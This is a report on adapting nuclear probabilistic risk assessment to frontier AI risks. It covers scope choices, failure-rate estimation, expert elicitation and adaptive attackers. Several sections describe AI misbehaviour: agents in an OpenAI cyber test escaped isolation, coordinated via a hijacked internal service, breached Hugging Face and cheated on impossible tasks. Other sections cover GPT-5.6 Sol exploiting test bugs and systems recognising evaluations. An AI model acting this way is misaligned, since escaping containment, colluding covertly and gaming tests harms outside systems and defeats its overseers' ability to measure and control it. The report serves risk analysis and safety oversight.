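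A sensible compromise would be for developers to estimate how often the intermediate event happens, and for a government body to estimate the harm per event once for all developers. For this to work, events must be roughly comparable across developers, so "unauthorised access" would need grades for the depth of access and the type of target.

Developers would also have to agree on a unit for their risk estimates. The aviation industry states risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. If a developer doubles its number of agent runs and each run has the same chance of causing a breach, the expected number of breaches per year doubles although no agent has become more dangerous. The yearly figure matters more to the public, while the figure per run is better for comparing two AI systems. If a developer reports either figure along with the number of runs per year, others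 can calculate the other.

### Three scopes and the Hugging Face incident

These choices can be combined into complete scope statements. The three below are illustrative.

| | Product scope | Operations scope | Society scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | An outsider's attempt to use a released AI system for ransomware | An unsanctioned action by any agent the developer runs, including in training and tests | Theft of model weights |
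| Inside the boundary | The released system, with its filters and account checks | All the developer's computing environments and staff procedures | The stolen model, its users and society's defences |
| Taken as given | Victims' security | Security of outside systems | The developer's security, as a single theft frequency |
| Stops at | Victims' losses | Unauthorised access to an outside system | Deaths and financial losses within five years |
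| Unit | Dollars a year | Events a year, with the number of runs | Expected deaths and dollars a year |
| Leaves out | Internal use, theft, agents acting on their own | Misuse by outsiders, theft, harm after access | Misuse of the developer's own service, agents acting on their own |

An incident in July 2026 shows how much depends on the choice. OpenAI was testing how well its AI systems could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with certain safeguards turned off so that the results would reflect their full abilities. Agents got out onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an internal research system that it did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial system, also took part, with reduced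 safeguards. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' involvement on 20 July and disclosed the incident the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks by mistake. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

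The product scope would have excluded the incident because it began in an internal evaluation, no outside user was attempting misuse, and the main system involved was not a product. OpenAI reports that its product safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. That is useful evidence for the product scope, but those safeguards were not running in the test. The society scope would also have excluded it, because the incident did not start with a theft.

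The operations scope covers July's attack, but an analyst using it could still have got the frequency badly wrong. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, according to METR. Suppose there were 20,000 and the analyst gave each an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking into an outside system. The expected number of break-ins would be 0.02, and the probability of 700 agents joining in would be effectively zero. But the agents were not independent. METR found that by working together they reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Treating a whole batch of runs as one unit would be better, and would also avoid the need to decide whether the attack was one event or 700.

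The two investigations chose different starting points. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents in training. OpenAI went back to May, when agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another. An event tree that starts in May has several extra branches at which staff could have intervened. An internal team saw some of the agents' activity in late May. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the cyber evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. They took the service offline and put fixes in place, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July.

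Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The missed opportunities probably had a common cause, as when two cooling systems fail together because they share a power supply. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or how significant the communication was.

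The operations scope would miss a theft or a criminal's misuse of a product, although it is easy to favour after July. A nuclear PRA includes many groups of initiating events within one boundary. A developer could do the same by starting with its whole operation, adding the systems it supplies to customers, and modelling misuse, theft and unsanctioned actions as separate groups.

### The completeness problem

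Once the boundary is right, an analyst still has to find the initiating events inside it. In a nuclear analysis, the search naturally ends when analysts have examined every source of radioactive material, barrier and safety function. Initiating events can vary endlessly, since a pipe can break anywhere along its length. But physics limits what a broken pipe can do, so analysts can cover all the variations with a manageable number of event groups.

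A general-purpose agent has no finite list of behaviours. An agent with ten tools can choose among 100,000 sequences of five steps, and many tasks take far more than five. Developers can't narrow these down from a design because, as Touzet and colleagues explain, they lack a complete blueprint of the system's internal logic. Training adjusts the internal structure to fit data, and nobody specifies it part by part. Wisakanto and colleagues add that AI systems can actively generate failure paths missing from the analyst's diagrams. OpenAI's agents did this when they turned a service for distributing software into a message board.

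The agent's surroundings do have a design, so an analyst can start with an unwanted result, such as the agent reaching an outside system, and work back through every connection that could allow it, without predicting what the agent will try to do. Before July, an analyst using this method could have identified the shared service as a possible way out, but would not have found the unknown flaws in that service. The method is also little help when harm passes through a permitted channel, as when a user acts on an agent's persuasive but false advice.

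### Partial remedies

Hazard taxonomies such as the one by Wisakanto and colleagues prompt assessors to consider things they might forget. The NRC warns that analysts who rely on predefined lists tend to consider which entries apply to their plant and overlook what is missing. They can also carry over old assumptions without noticing, and lists go out of date. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards therefore recommended searching first without existing lists. An AI assessor could do this and still use a taxonomy afterwards as a check. The NRC also wants a team of at least three people with a broad range of expertise. These precautions help, but a taxonomy still omits whatever its compilers did not think of, and nobody can examine every combination of hazards, since a list of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three.

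Developers can also add events to the list after incidents, but each addition has to be general enough to be useful. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws its staff had found, and within days the agents were exploiting a different one. A broader lesson is that impossible tasks encourage agents to look for ways around the rules. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its AI systems, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. A developer could look for such tasks before its next test.

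To draw lessons like this, investigators need to know which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the proposed fixes address the cause. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Developers also have to be willing to let investigators in, and METR acknowledges that it knew while writing its report that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. A list based on incidents also leaves out events that have not happened yet, including the worst catastrophes.

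By including an explicit allowance for unmodelled events, a developer at least acknowledges that its list is incomplete. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, but it is hard to know how large the buffer should be. The developer could check how many past incidents were on its list before they happened. If the list had included 7 out of 10, the developer could divide its estimated frequency by 0.7, which would raise the estimate by 43%. With only ten incidents, however, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 90%, so the right multiplier could be as low as 1.1 or as high as 2.5.

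This calculation also assumes that future surprises will be about as common as past ones, and it ignores their severity. The allowance does not show staff anything specific to fix. For very rare events, the allowance may be much larger than the modelled risk, in which case better modelling would hardly change the total. A developer could choose an allowance small enough to keep its total under a limit, so a regulator would probably want to set the method for calculating the allowance.

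For new reactor designs, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended a licensing route with additional testing and monitoring, similar to prototype testing. A developer could likewise release an agent to a few users or limit its access, and watch for behaviour that is not on the list. This can catch events that nobody predicted, but only if the events start small and somebody acts on the signs. In OpenAI's case, the monitoring tools raised alerts two weeks before the attack, but the agents still reached Hugging Face.

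## Estimating probabilities without failure data

Once an analyst has decided where sequences start and end, they must still estimate a probability for every branch in between. Nuclear analysts get many of these probabilities by counting equipment failures, but AI developers have far less failure data. SaferAI has made the best-documented attempt to fill this gap with expert judgement.

### From plant records to a failure rate

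Suppose a plant runs ten similar pumps for ten years and two failures occur. The record covers 100 component-years, so the simplest estimate is 0.02 failures per pump per year. This method is unreliable when failures are rare. With no failures, it would give an implausible rate of zero.

Bayesian estimation gives a nonzero failure rate even when the record contains no failures. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the rate chosen before looking at the record, and updates it with the record. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for an analyst who wants the estimate to depend almost entirely on the record. For failures counted over time, it has the same effect on the mean as adding half a failure. Two failures in 100 component-years give a mean of 2.5/100, or 0.025 a year, and no failures would give 0.005. The 90% range around the 0.025 estimate is roughly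 0.006 to 0.055, so even a decade of records from ten pumps leaves almost a tenfold uncertainty.

Records from other plants can narrow the range of plausible failure rates. The NRC expects analysts to use relevant evidence from the industry, the design and the plant itself, and to account for the equipment's operating conditions. If a plant's pumps have failed twice in 100 component-years and the analyst treats industry experience as worth one failure in another 100, the combined record is three failures in 200 component-years, or 0.015 a year. If pumps elsewhere differ a lot from the plant's, the analyst should give the industry experience less weight. At a tenth of the weight, the estimate is about 0.019 a year.

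This works because the industry has many similar machines. The NRC's own plant models use data from across the industry, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Watching Trends*, and the United States had 92 operating reactors when the article appeared.

### Why copies of an AI system are not a population

Pumps of the same type wear out separately, so each adds some information about the type. Copies of a trained model are identical and share the same flaws, so a developer that runs a million copies does not get a million separate tests of the model. Their use provides evidence about how often people trigger known flaws, but little about the next model, which may have different flaws, or about the same model with new tools and safeguards.

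*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting work on superintelligence. Its author, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, contrasts the years or decades of data behind industrial estimates with the benchmarks that AI developers have. The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal work, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tyre. Hidden failures make failure rates especially hard to estimate. A filter that misses a dangerous request may leave no record, so a developer's log gives only a minimum count of failures.

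A risk model also needs to include how often safeguards are checked, because this affects how long a failure stays hidden. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractor traffic for eleven months. Suppose staff at another company disable a filter by mistake once every ten years. The filter is off about 9% of the time if they take eleven months to notice, but only about 0.1% of the time if someone checks it every week.

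### What a clean test record can establish

Developers who see no failures in testing can still estimate an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose an AI system passes 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were *p*, it would pass them all with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The analyst can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

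An upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate is weak for a widely used system, because it allows 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. The developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to ten failures in 10 million uses.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers wrote 300 prompts and reworded each one ten times, the 3,000 results might carry little more information than 300, and the bound would be closer to 1 in 100. The bound also applies only to use that resembles the test. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind the testers never tried, and half of those fail. Those uses alone would produce 50,000 failures in 10 million uses, five times the maximum implied by the bound. The bound would be weaker still if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

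### Two safeguards with a common weakness

Nearly all developers use more than one safeguard, and multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives a very small number. Suppose a filter and a separate monitor each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If they fail independently, about 1 dangerous request in 10,000 will get past both.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both, perhaps because the developer trained them on the same examples. The shared cause defeats both in 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001, of cases. The remaining failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081, of cases. Both safeguards therefore fail together in about 0.00108 of cases, or about 1 in 900. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would lower the joint failure rate only to about 1 in 1,000, though a developer that treated the three as independent might claim one in a million.

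The NRC expects PRAs to include these common-cause failures. A developer has few past joint failures to learn from, but it can send the same 10,000 attacks at both safeguards and count how many get past both. About one would if the safeguards failed independently, compared with about eleven given the shared weakness. This test covers only the kinds of attack testers think of, but it is much better than multiplying two separate test results.

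### SaferAI's substitute for failure data

When analysts can't count failures or run tests, they can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from specialists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI did this for its cyber models, which multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the harm per successful attack.

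They first estimated a baseline for each value, which assumes that attackers get no useful help from AI. They used reports from government agencies, the police, security companies and the media, mostly covering the previous two or three years, and one expert reviewed each scenario. These sources have gaps because attackers publicise their successes but not their failures, and victims often conceal attacks or never notice them. Few sources give success rates for individual steps, and sources often disagree widely about the same statistic.

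SaferAI then linked the baseline to AI systems' scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks, chosen from the two dozen it considered. Cybench has 40 exercises in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. The risk model represents an AI system's score by the hardest task the system can complete. Neither benchmark tests persuasion, which phishing depends on, and AI systems may master the tasks in different orders.

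SaferAI then asked experts what a given score would mean for real attacks. It approached 43, and nine accepted. They considered one scenario, in which a capable criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware. A typical question was how likely the group would be to complete a particular step if its AI system could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. There were ten inputs with five difficulty levels each, so a full set had 50 questions. SaferAI reduced that number by skipping steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

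The experts followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert privately gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and privately answered again. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence without pushing anyone towards consensus, according to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), which describes an earlier study of a single attack step. SaferAI then fitted distributions to the answers and combined them by random sampling.

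The exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. The cost is small for a company spending billions on computing, but eight weeks is slow if the company must repeat the work for each release. It may not have to, because the experts' answers connect scores to risk. Until AI systems solve every task, a developer can look up a new system's scores and use the existing answers to estimate its risk. The setting that SaferAI calls "state of the art" dates from October 2025, so it is a poor guide to current systems.

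The answers varied in quality. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. A reviewer would want every expert's answers and reasons, because an average shows none of this.

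### Language models as experts

SaferAI lacked the resources to repeat the exercise for the other eight of its nine scenarios, so it used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with five invented expert personas. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where Murray and colleagues could compare the two methods, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the risk model multiplies its inputs. If the language model's estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per attack were each half the human experts', the total would be an eighth as large. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times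 the language model's.

The language model also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task. These predictions contradict each other, because that system could by definition solve the easier tasks too. In two of the nine scenarios, the risk model showed AI reducing total risk. SaferAI gives two explanations. The language model predicted that current AI tools would mislead or slow down some attackers, which is possible. But it also replaced lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even if the best guess doesn't change, so part of the apparent reduction came from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

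Close agreement with human experts wouldn't make the estimates correct, since the experts could be wrong too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the method is circular, because the tool making the estimate has much the same architecture as the systems being assessed. Several of these researchers work at SaferAI, so this is partly self-criticism.

### Independence and validation

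In SaferAI's risk models, experts estimate the probability of each attack step on the assumption that the previous step succeeded. This is sound if attackers can't reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. But the models treat other inputs, such as the number of attackers and the loss per attack, as independent once the benchmark score is fixed. Sampling one expert's answers at a time preserves some correlation between these inputs, since a pessimist may give high values throughout, but it does not represent a causal link between them.

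Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independent inputs and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating the dependencies could add more uncertainty than it removes, because ten inputs have 45 pairs and experts who struggle to give one probability may do worse with a correlation. A developer could at least show how much the independence assumption matters by recalculating the total with errors that rise and fall together, as in the invented ransomware estimate.

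SaferAI has not compared its results with incident data, and advises against using the numbers for decisions without further validation. For catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues see no way to check models against past events, as insurers do with flood models. Analysts can check the predicted number of ransomware attacks against incident reports, but the uplift from AI is hard to check even there. Incident reports seldom record what the AI contributed, and as criminals adopt AI, analysts lose their comparison group of unaided attackers. Controlled studies with and without AI can replace some of that evidence, but nobody can run one with a government's elite hackers attacking real targets.

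### Asking for the total or for the parts

A commenter on SaferAI's post about this work suggested that it would be simpler to give cybersecurity experts a full description of the AI system and ask what annual damage they expect. The commenter thought this would be more accurate because multiplying estimates leaves out considerations that could each greatly change the answer. For example, criminals launch more attacks when attacks become more profitable, victims invest in security when losses mount, governments may intervene, and AI may enable new kinds of attack. The commenter argued that experts can account for all of this in a single estimate. The commenter agreed that explicit models help auditors, but thought that modelling contributes much more to nuclear risk assessment than to cybersecurity.

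SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. It cited a textbook that describes studies from 1988 to 1996 supporting the practice of breaking questions down, but acknowledged that these studies may not apply and that multiplication could undo the benefit. It also wanted to know where the risk comes from, which a single total can't show, and worried that experts asked for a total would each imagine a different scenario. The critic did not accept easier agreement as an advantage, arguing that if experts agree about the parts but not about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combine the parts, and the procedure hides that disagreement.

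In the invented ransomware estimate, suppose better AI raises the chance of success from 2% to 4%. If nothing else changes, the expected loss doubles from $10 million to $20 million. If the higher profits also attract 50% more attempts, the loss is $30 million. If victims then improve their backups and the chance of success falls to 2.5%, it is about $19 million. The critic is right that these reactions matter, but an analyst can include them once somebody has thought of them. SaferAI's models assume fixed defences, which is a fault in those models rather than in decomposition. The possibility of a new kind of attack is a stronger objection, because the table has no row for it.

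Decomposition also compounds the errors in its inputs, and better modelling does not remove this problem. The four inputs of the ransomware estimate were each uncertain by a factor of two, which left the total uncertain by a factor of four, assuming independent errors. With ten such inputs, the total would be uncertain by a factor of about nine, or about 1,000 if all ten errors went the same way. An expert who could estimate the total to within a factor of five would do better than the ten-input model even with independent errors, but nobody has shown that experts can do this for AI-assisted cybercrime.

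But a reviewer can do very little with a total alone. Suppose three experts put the annual loss at $5 million, $20 million and $80 million. If they also estimated the parts, the reviewer may find that they agree about the chance of success but disagree about the number of criminals, which somebody could investigate. The critic's case on accuracy seems stronger wherever attackers and defenders react to each other, but estimating the parts is clearly more useful for review.

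A developer can use both methods. It could ask experts for the total first, so that the calculated result does not influence them, and then work through the parts. A tenfold gap between the two estimates would suggest that one of them left something out. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend comparing several risk models, and note that models with very different totals may still show the same safeguard to be the most helpful. Agreement is weaker evidence, however, if the same experts supplied all the inputs. To find out which method is more accurate, researchers would have to score both against what actually happened. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) describes such a comparison.

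### Reactors that have never run

The closest nuclear parallel is a new reactor design with no operating history. US regulators still use numerical risk estimates for such designs. According to Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, PRA is central to classifying safety equipment and planning for emergencies under the licensing rule that the NRC approved in March 2026, and applicants are expected to cover risks from novel fuels and coolants.

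Under Regulatory Guide 1.247, the NRC's trial guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, an analyst can provide less detail for an unbuilt design than for a plant with years of operation, but still has to address every element of the PRA, including the failure data and their uncertainty. AI developers could immediately adopt the same rule, so that a developer without operating experience could provide a less detailed analysis but could not leave out any element.

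The guide's history shows how slowly such methods mature. The NRC issued it in March 2022 for a two-year trial. In August 2026 the NRC reissued it with minimal changes for another trial, because staff think testing the guide on actual applications is the best way to resolve the remaining technical issues. The public can comment until 19 October, and three more years of trial use will follow.

A rule the NRC finalised in October 2026 also lets applicants reuse data from demonstration reactors built under government energy and defence programmes, but they must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that some commenters feared this would weaken independent review, and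 that the agency replied it would still conduct its own. An AI developer that relies on tests of an earlier system could similarly list changes in training, tools, safeguards and users that might affect safety.

The parallel is limited because an unfamiliar reactor still contains pumps, valves and circuit breakers with long reliability records, while a trained model has no such parts. Developers can collect similar data on the rest of an AI system, such as how often staff misconfigure a network, how quickly they respond to alerts and how often account checks let a banned user back in. They could estimate these inputs much as a nuclear analyst would, and reserve expert judgement for the model's behaviour and the attackers' choices.

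### What a reviewer should demand

Every input needs a definition precise enough that two people would count the same thing. The developer should say whether the value comes from a count, a test, a comparison with another system or someone's judgement, and should supply the underlying record. For a test, the record should include the number of trials and how they differ from real use. For expert judgement, it should include how the developer chose the experts, what it asked them and what each answered. Each input also needs a range, a list of other inputs that could be wrong for the same reason, and a statement of what observation would lead the developer to change the value.

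For the invented ransomware estimate, a reviewer might ask for the following.

| Input | What the reviewer should ask for |
|---|---|
| 200 actors | The rule for counting one actor, and an estimate of those nobody has detected |
| 5 attempts per actor a year | Whether the figure rises when attacks become more profitable |
| 20% of attempts get into the network | The number of trials, and how the tested networks differ from real victims' |
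| 25% of break-ins lead to control | Evidence from networks that attackers have already entered |
| 40% of those end in permanent data loss | The assumed quality of victims' backups, and the date of the data |
| $500,000 lost per success | The average as well as the typical loss, with rare, very large losses estimated separately |

A reviewer with little time should start with the input with the widest range. In a model that only multiplies its inputs, a 10% error in any of them changes the total by 10%, so the input with the widest relative range adds the most uncertainty. If the developer knows the number of attempts to within 20% but the number of actors only to within a factor of ten, refining the estimate of attempts will barely change the uncertainty in the total.

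## Modelling attackers who adapt and systems that react to tests

Unlike a failing pump, an attacker chooses the target, method and timing, and can change all three after meeting a defence. In the invented nuclear plant, two independent cooling systems fail together by chance once in 10,000 demands. An intruder who can reach both can disable both every time. If the systems share a power supply, the intruder only has to reach that supply.

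The same thing happens with AI safeguards. Suppose a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 100. A criminal who discovers a request that gets through can reuse it and pass it on, so the filter's miss rate for that criminal is close to 100%. The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is therefore often a better measure of its strength than the share of dangerous requests it misses.

### How US regulation treats sabotage

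Nuclear regulators deal with this problem mostly outside the PRA. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC excludes "sabotage, malevolent acts" from the human failures that analysts model. The guide's list of hazards includes meteorites and fog, but not attacks. Deliberate security threats are the only hazards that the joint PRA standard explicitly excludes, according to the scope statement reproduced by GlobalSpec. A plant's core damage frequency therefore excludes terrorism, so a plant with a very low frequency could still be easy to attack.

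For sabotage, the NRC relies on a design basis threat, a general description of the adversaries that a plant's physical protection must be able to defend against. The NRC has had one in its regulations since 1979. It sets the maximum severity of attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel (Congressional Research Service, 2012). In its 2007 revision, the NRC assumed, among other things, that attackers could split into several teams and enter from several points. The operator must be able to stop such attackers but does not have to estimate how often they will come.

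The NRC tests this with staged attacks. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, inspectors study drills, security plans and earlier inspection reports to find a plant's likely weaknesses, then design commando-style attacks to probe them. The mock attackers try to destroy or damage key equipment while the plant's guards try to stop them. Before September 2001, each site had such an inspection about once every eight years, and the attackers often included guards from the same plant or from other operators, which made the tests inconsistent. Inspections now happen every three years, with attackers who are trained to NRC standards and kept separate from the plant's guards.

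That is still a small number of trials. If a plant's defences fail against one in five such attacks, the plant has about an even chance of passing three inspections in a row over nine years. AI developers could stage attacks on their safeguards far more often, since they don't have to arrange a mock battle at a working power station.

The separation between PRA and security is becoming less strict. Campbell says that PRA is central to security planning under the optional licensing rule that the NRC approved in March. A rule that the NRC (2026) proposed in June would also let operators look for equipment that the attackers in the design basis threat could disable and whose loss would inevitably lead to a large radioactive release. If there were none, even assuming that guards and operators did nothing, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical security rule. An analyst could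 use a PRA's accident sequences to help find such equipment, but would still not need an attack frequency.

The proposal would also loosen the rules on how operators prepare for the attackers. It would drop the minimum of ten armed responders and require each guard to take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. In an NRC press release (2026), chairman Ho Nieh said the rule would eliminate unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that it would let owners dramatically weaken their protection. It is hard to judge who is right, partly because the regulation produces no risk figure that would rise if protection got worse.

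The nuclear precedent is therefore less helpful for misuse than for accidents. A developer that estimates how many ransomware attacks criminals will attempt in a year is estimating something the nuclear standard leaves out. Such estimates may still be feasible, since ransomware attacks are far more common than attacks on reactors. But nuclear peer reviewers were not checking estimates of attack frequency, so a regulator could not cite their decades of reviews as evidence that such estimates are reliable.

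### When success attracts more attempts

In the ransomware estimate, the number of attempts depends partly on how often they succeed. The invented figures below show how the two inputs change over a series of reactions.

| Stage | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| A better AI system doubles the chance of success | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
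| The better return doubles the attempts | 2,000 | 4% | 80 |
| Likely victims improve their defences | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| The poorer return drives criminals away | 500 | 1% | 5 |

At $500,000 per success, the annual loss rises from $10 million to $40 million and then falls to $2.5 million. The AI system is the same in the last four rows. A developer that multiplied the new chance of success by last year's number of attempts would predict 40 successes, which is half the true number if only the criminals had reacted and eight times the true number once everyone had.

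The order and speed of these reactions matter as much as their size. Criminals can probably adopt a new tool faster than a hospital can replace its computers, so the conditions in the worst row could last for years. The final row may also understate the total harm, because some criminals who abandon ransomware may take up fraud, which this risk model does not cover.

Attempts also need not rise in exact proportion to the chance of success. Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $1,500 and a successful one brings in a ransom of $100,000. At a 2% chance of success, the average attempt earns $2,000, for a profit of $500. At 4%, it earns $4,000, for a profit of $2,500. Doubling the chance of success multiplies the profit by five, so the number of attempts might much more than double.

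### Three ways to model an attacker

An analyst can avoid predicting the number of attempts and estimate only the chance that an attempt succeeds. Staged attacks can test this estimate, and the nuclear exercises measure something similar. But a better AI system may also change who attacks. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 2% of the time. With a better system, they make the same number of attempts but succeed 4% of the time, while newcomers make another 2,000 attempts and succeed 1% of the time. The number of victims triples from 20 to 60, but the average chance of success across all 3,000 attempts is still 2%. Separate estimates for each type of attacker would show that the original criminals succeed more often, but not how many newcomers there are.

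Modelling incentives can capture this kind of change. With the costs above, ransomware breaks even at a success rate of 1.5%. A safeguard that lowers the rate from 2% to 1.4% would reduce successful attacks by 30% if the number of attempts stayed constant, but it would also make the average attempt unprofitable and might stop most of them. However, if the AI system also cuts the cost of an attempt to $500, the break-even rate drops to 0.5% and the same safeguard would leave plenty of profit. The conclusion depends heavily on criminals' costs and earnings, which analysts would often have to obtain through expert elicitation. The method is also much less useful for attackers who don't want money, such as a group that wants to cause mass casualties and may make its one attempt even if it is unlikely to succeed.

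The third option is to copy the design basis threat. A government could describe a reference attacker, such as a team of three experienced people with a month, $20,000 and no inside help, and require developers to show that their safeguards withstand this team. Every developer would face the same test. The government could use intelligence that companies don't have, and nobody would need to guess how many such teams exist. If the threat is theft of model weights, the test would cover the developer's security instead of its product safeguards.

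A pass against the reference attacker can't be added to an expected loss in dollars, and it gives little information about attackers who are stronger or more numerous. A nuclear plant has to repel one assault at one site, while a developer may face a huge number of weak attempts at once. If each of a million attempts has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about 100 will succeed, even though a skilled team might fail in a month of trying. The description of the reference attacker would also go out of date as attackers got better tools.

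The choice should probably depend on the kind of misuse. For ransomware, a developer can combine the chance of success with recorded attempts and recalculate the total under several assumptions about how attackers respond. For help with a biological weapon, any frequency of attempts would be largely a guess, so a reference attacker seems a better basis for a decision. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they compared similarly combined deterministic guarantees for unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks, but they warn that current AI systems are too opaque for strong guarantees. If a system withstood a reference attacker, that would be evidence from a limited number of trials, not proof.

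### Systems that recognise a test

The NRC tells operators in advance when it will stage an attack, partly for safety and partly so they can post a second set of guards to protect the plant during the exercise. Guards who know the date may perform better than usual. AI developers face a similar problem even when they give no notice, because an AI system may detect from the task or its surroundings that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

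In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. A system that recognises a test may or may not behave differently in it. If it does, any failure rate measured in the test may be wrong for real use.

Suppose a system always behaves well when it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises 2% of tests, its real failure rate is about 1.02 times the measured rate, and if it recognises 20.6%, about 1.26 times. The 3,000 trials without a failure in the previous section gave an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. If the system recognised 20.6% of those trials, only about 2,380 are informative, and the limit rises to about 1 in 800.

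These corrections are small compared with the other uncertainties in a risk model, but they are probably too small. The calculation assumes that the system recognises tests at random. If it mostly recognises tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, the most important tests lose the most value. The true recognition rate may also be higher than the measured one, since a system may recognise a test without leaving any detectable sign. At 90% recognition, the real failure rate would be ten times the measured one. The tenfold rise within a single training run also means that a correction calculated for one version of a system may be badly wrong for the next.

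### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even when researchers can see exactly what a system did in a test, they may not know how to score it. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI systems that took part in the Hugging Face attack a few weeks later. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counted the system as cheating when it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task did not allow, such as extracting a hidden answer instead of solving the problem.

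| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR still concluded that the system was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared. A reviewer should therefore not treat that conclusion as a result of the time-horizon test.

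How to score cheating on a test depends on which input to the risk model the score will supply. An analyst estimating whether the system can do honest research unaided has good reason to count cheating as failure, although this may underestimate a system that could have solved the task properly had it tried. If the input is how much the system could help a criminal, the rules of the test are largely irrelevant, and skill at exploiting bugs may be just what the criminal needs. If the input is how often agents take unsanctioned actions, cheating is the behaviour being measured, and discarding it would lose the best data.

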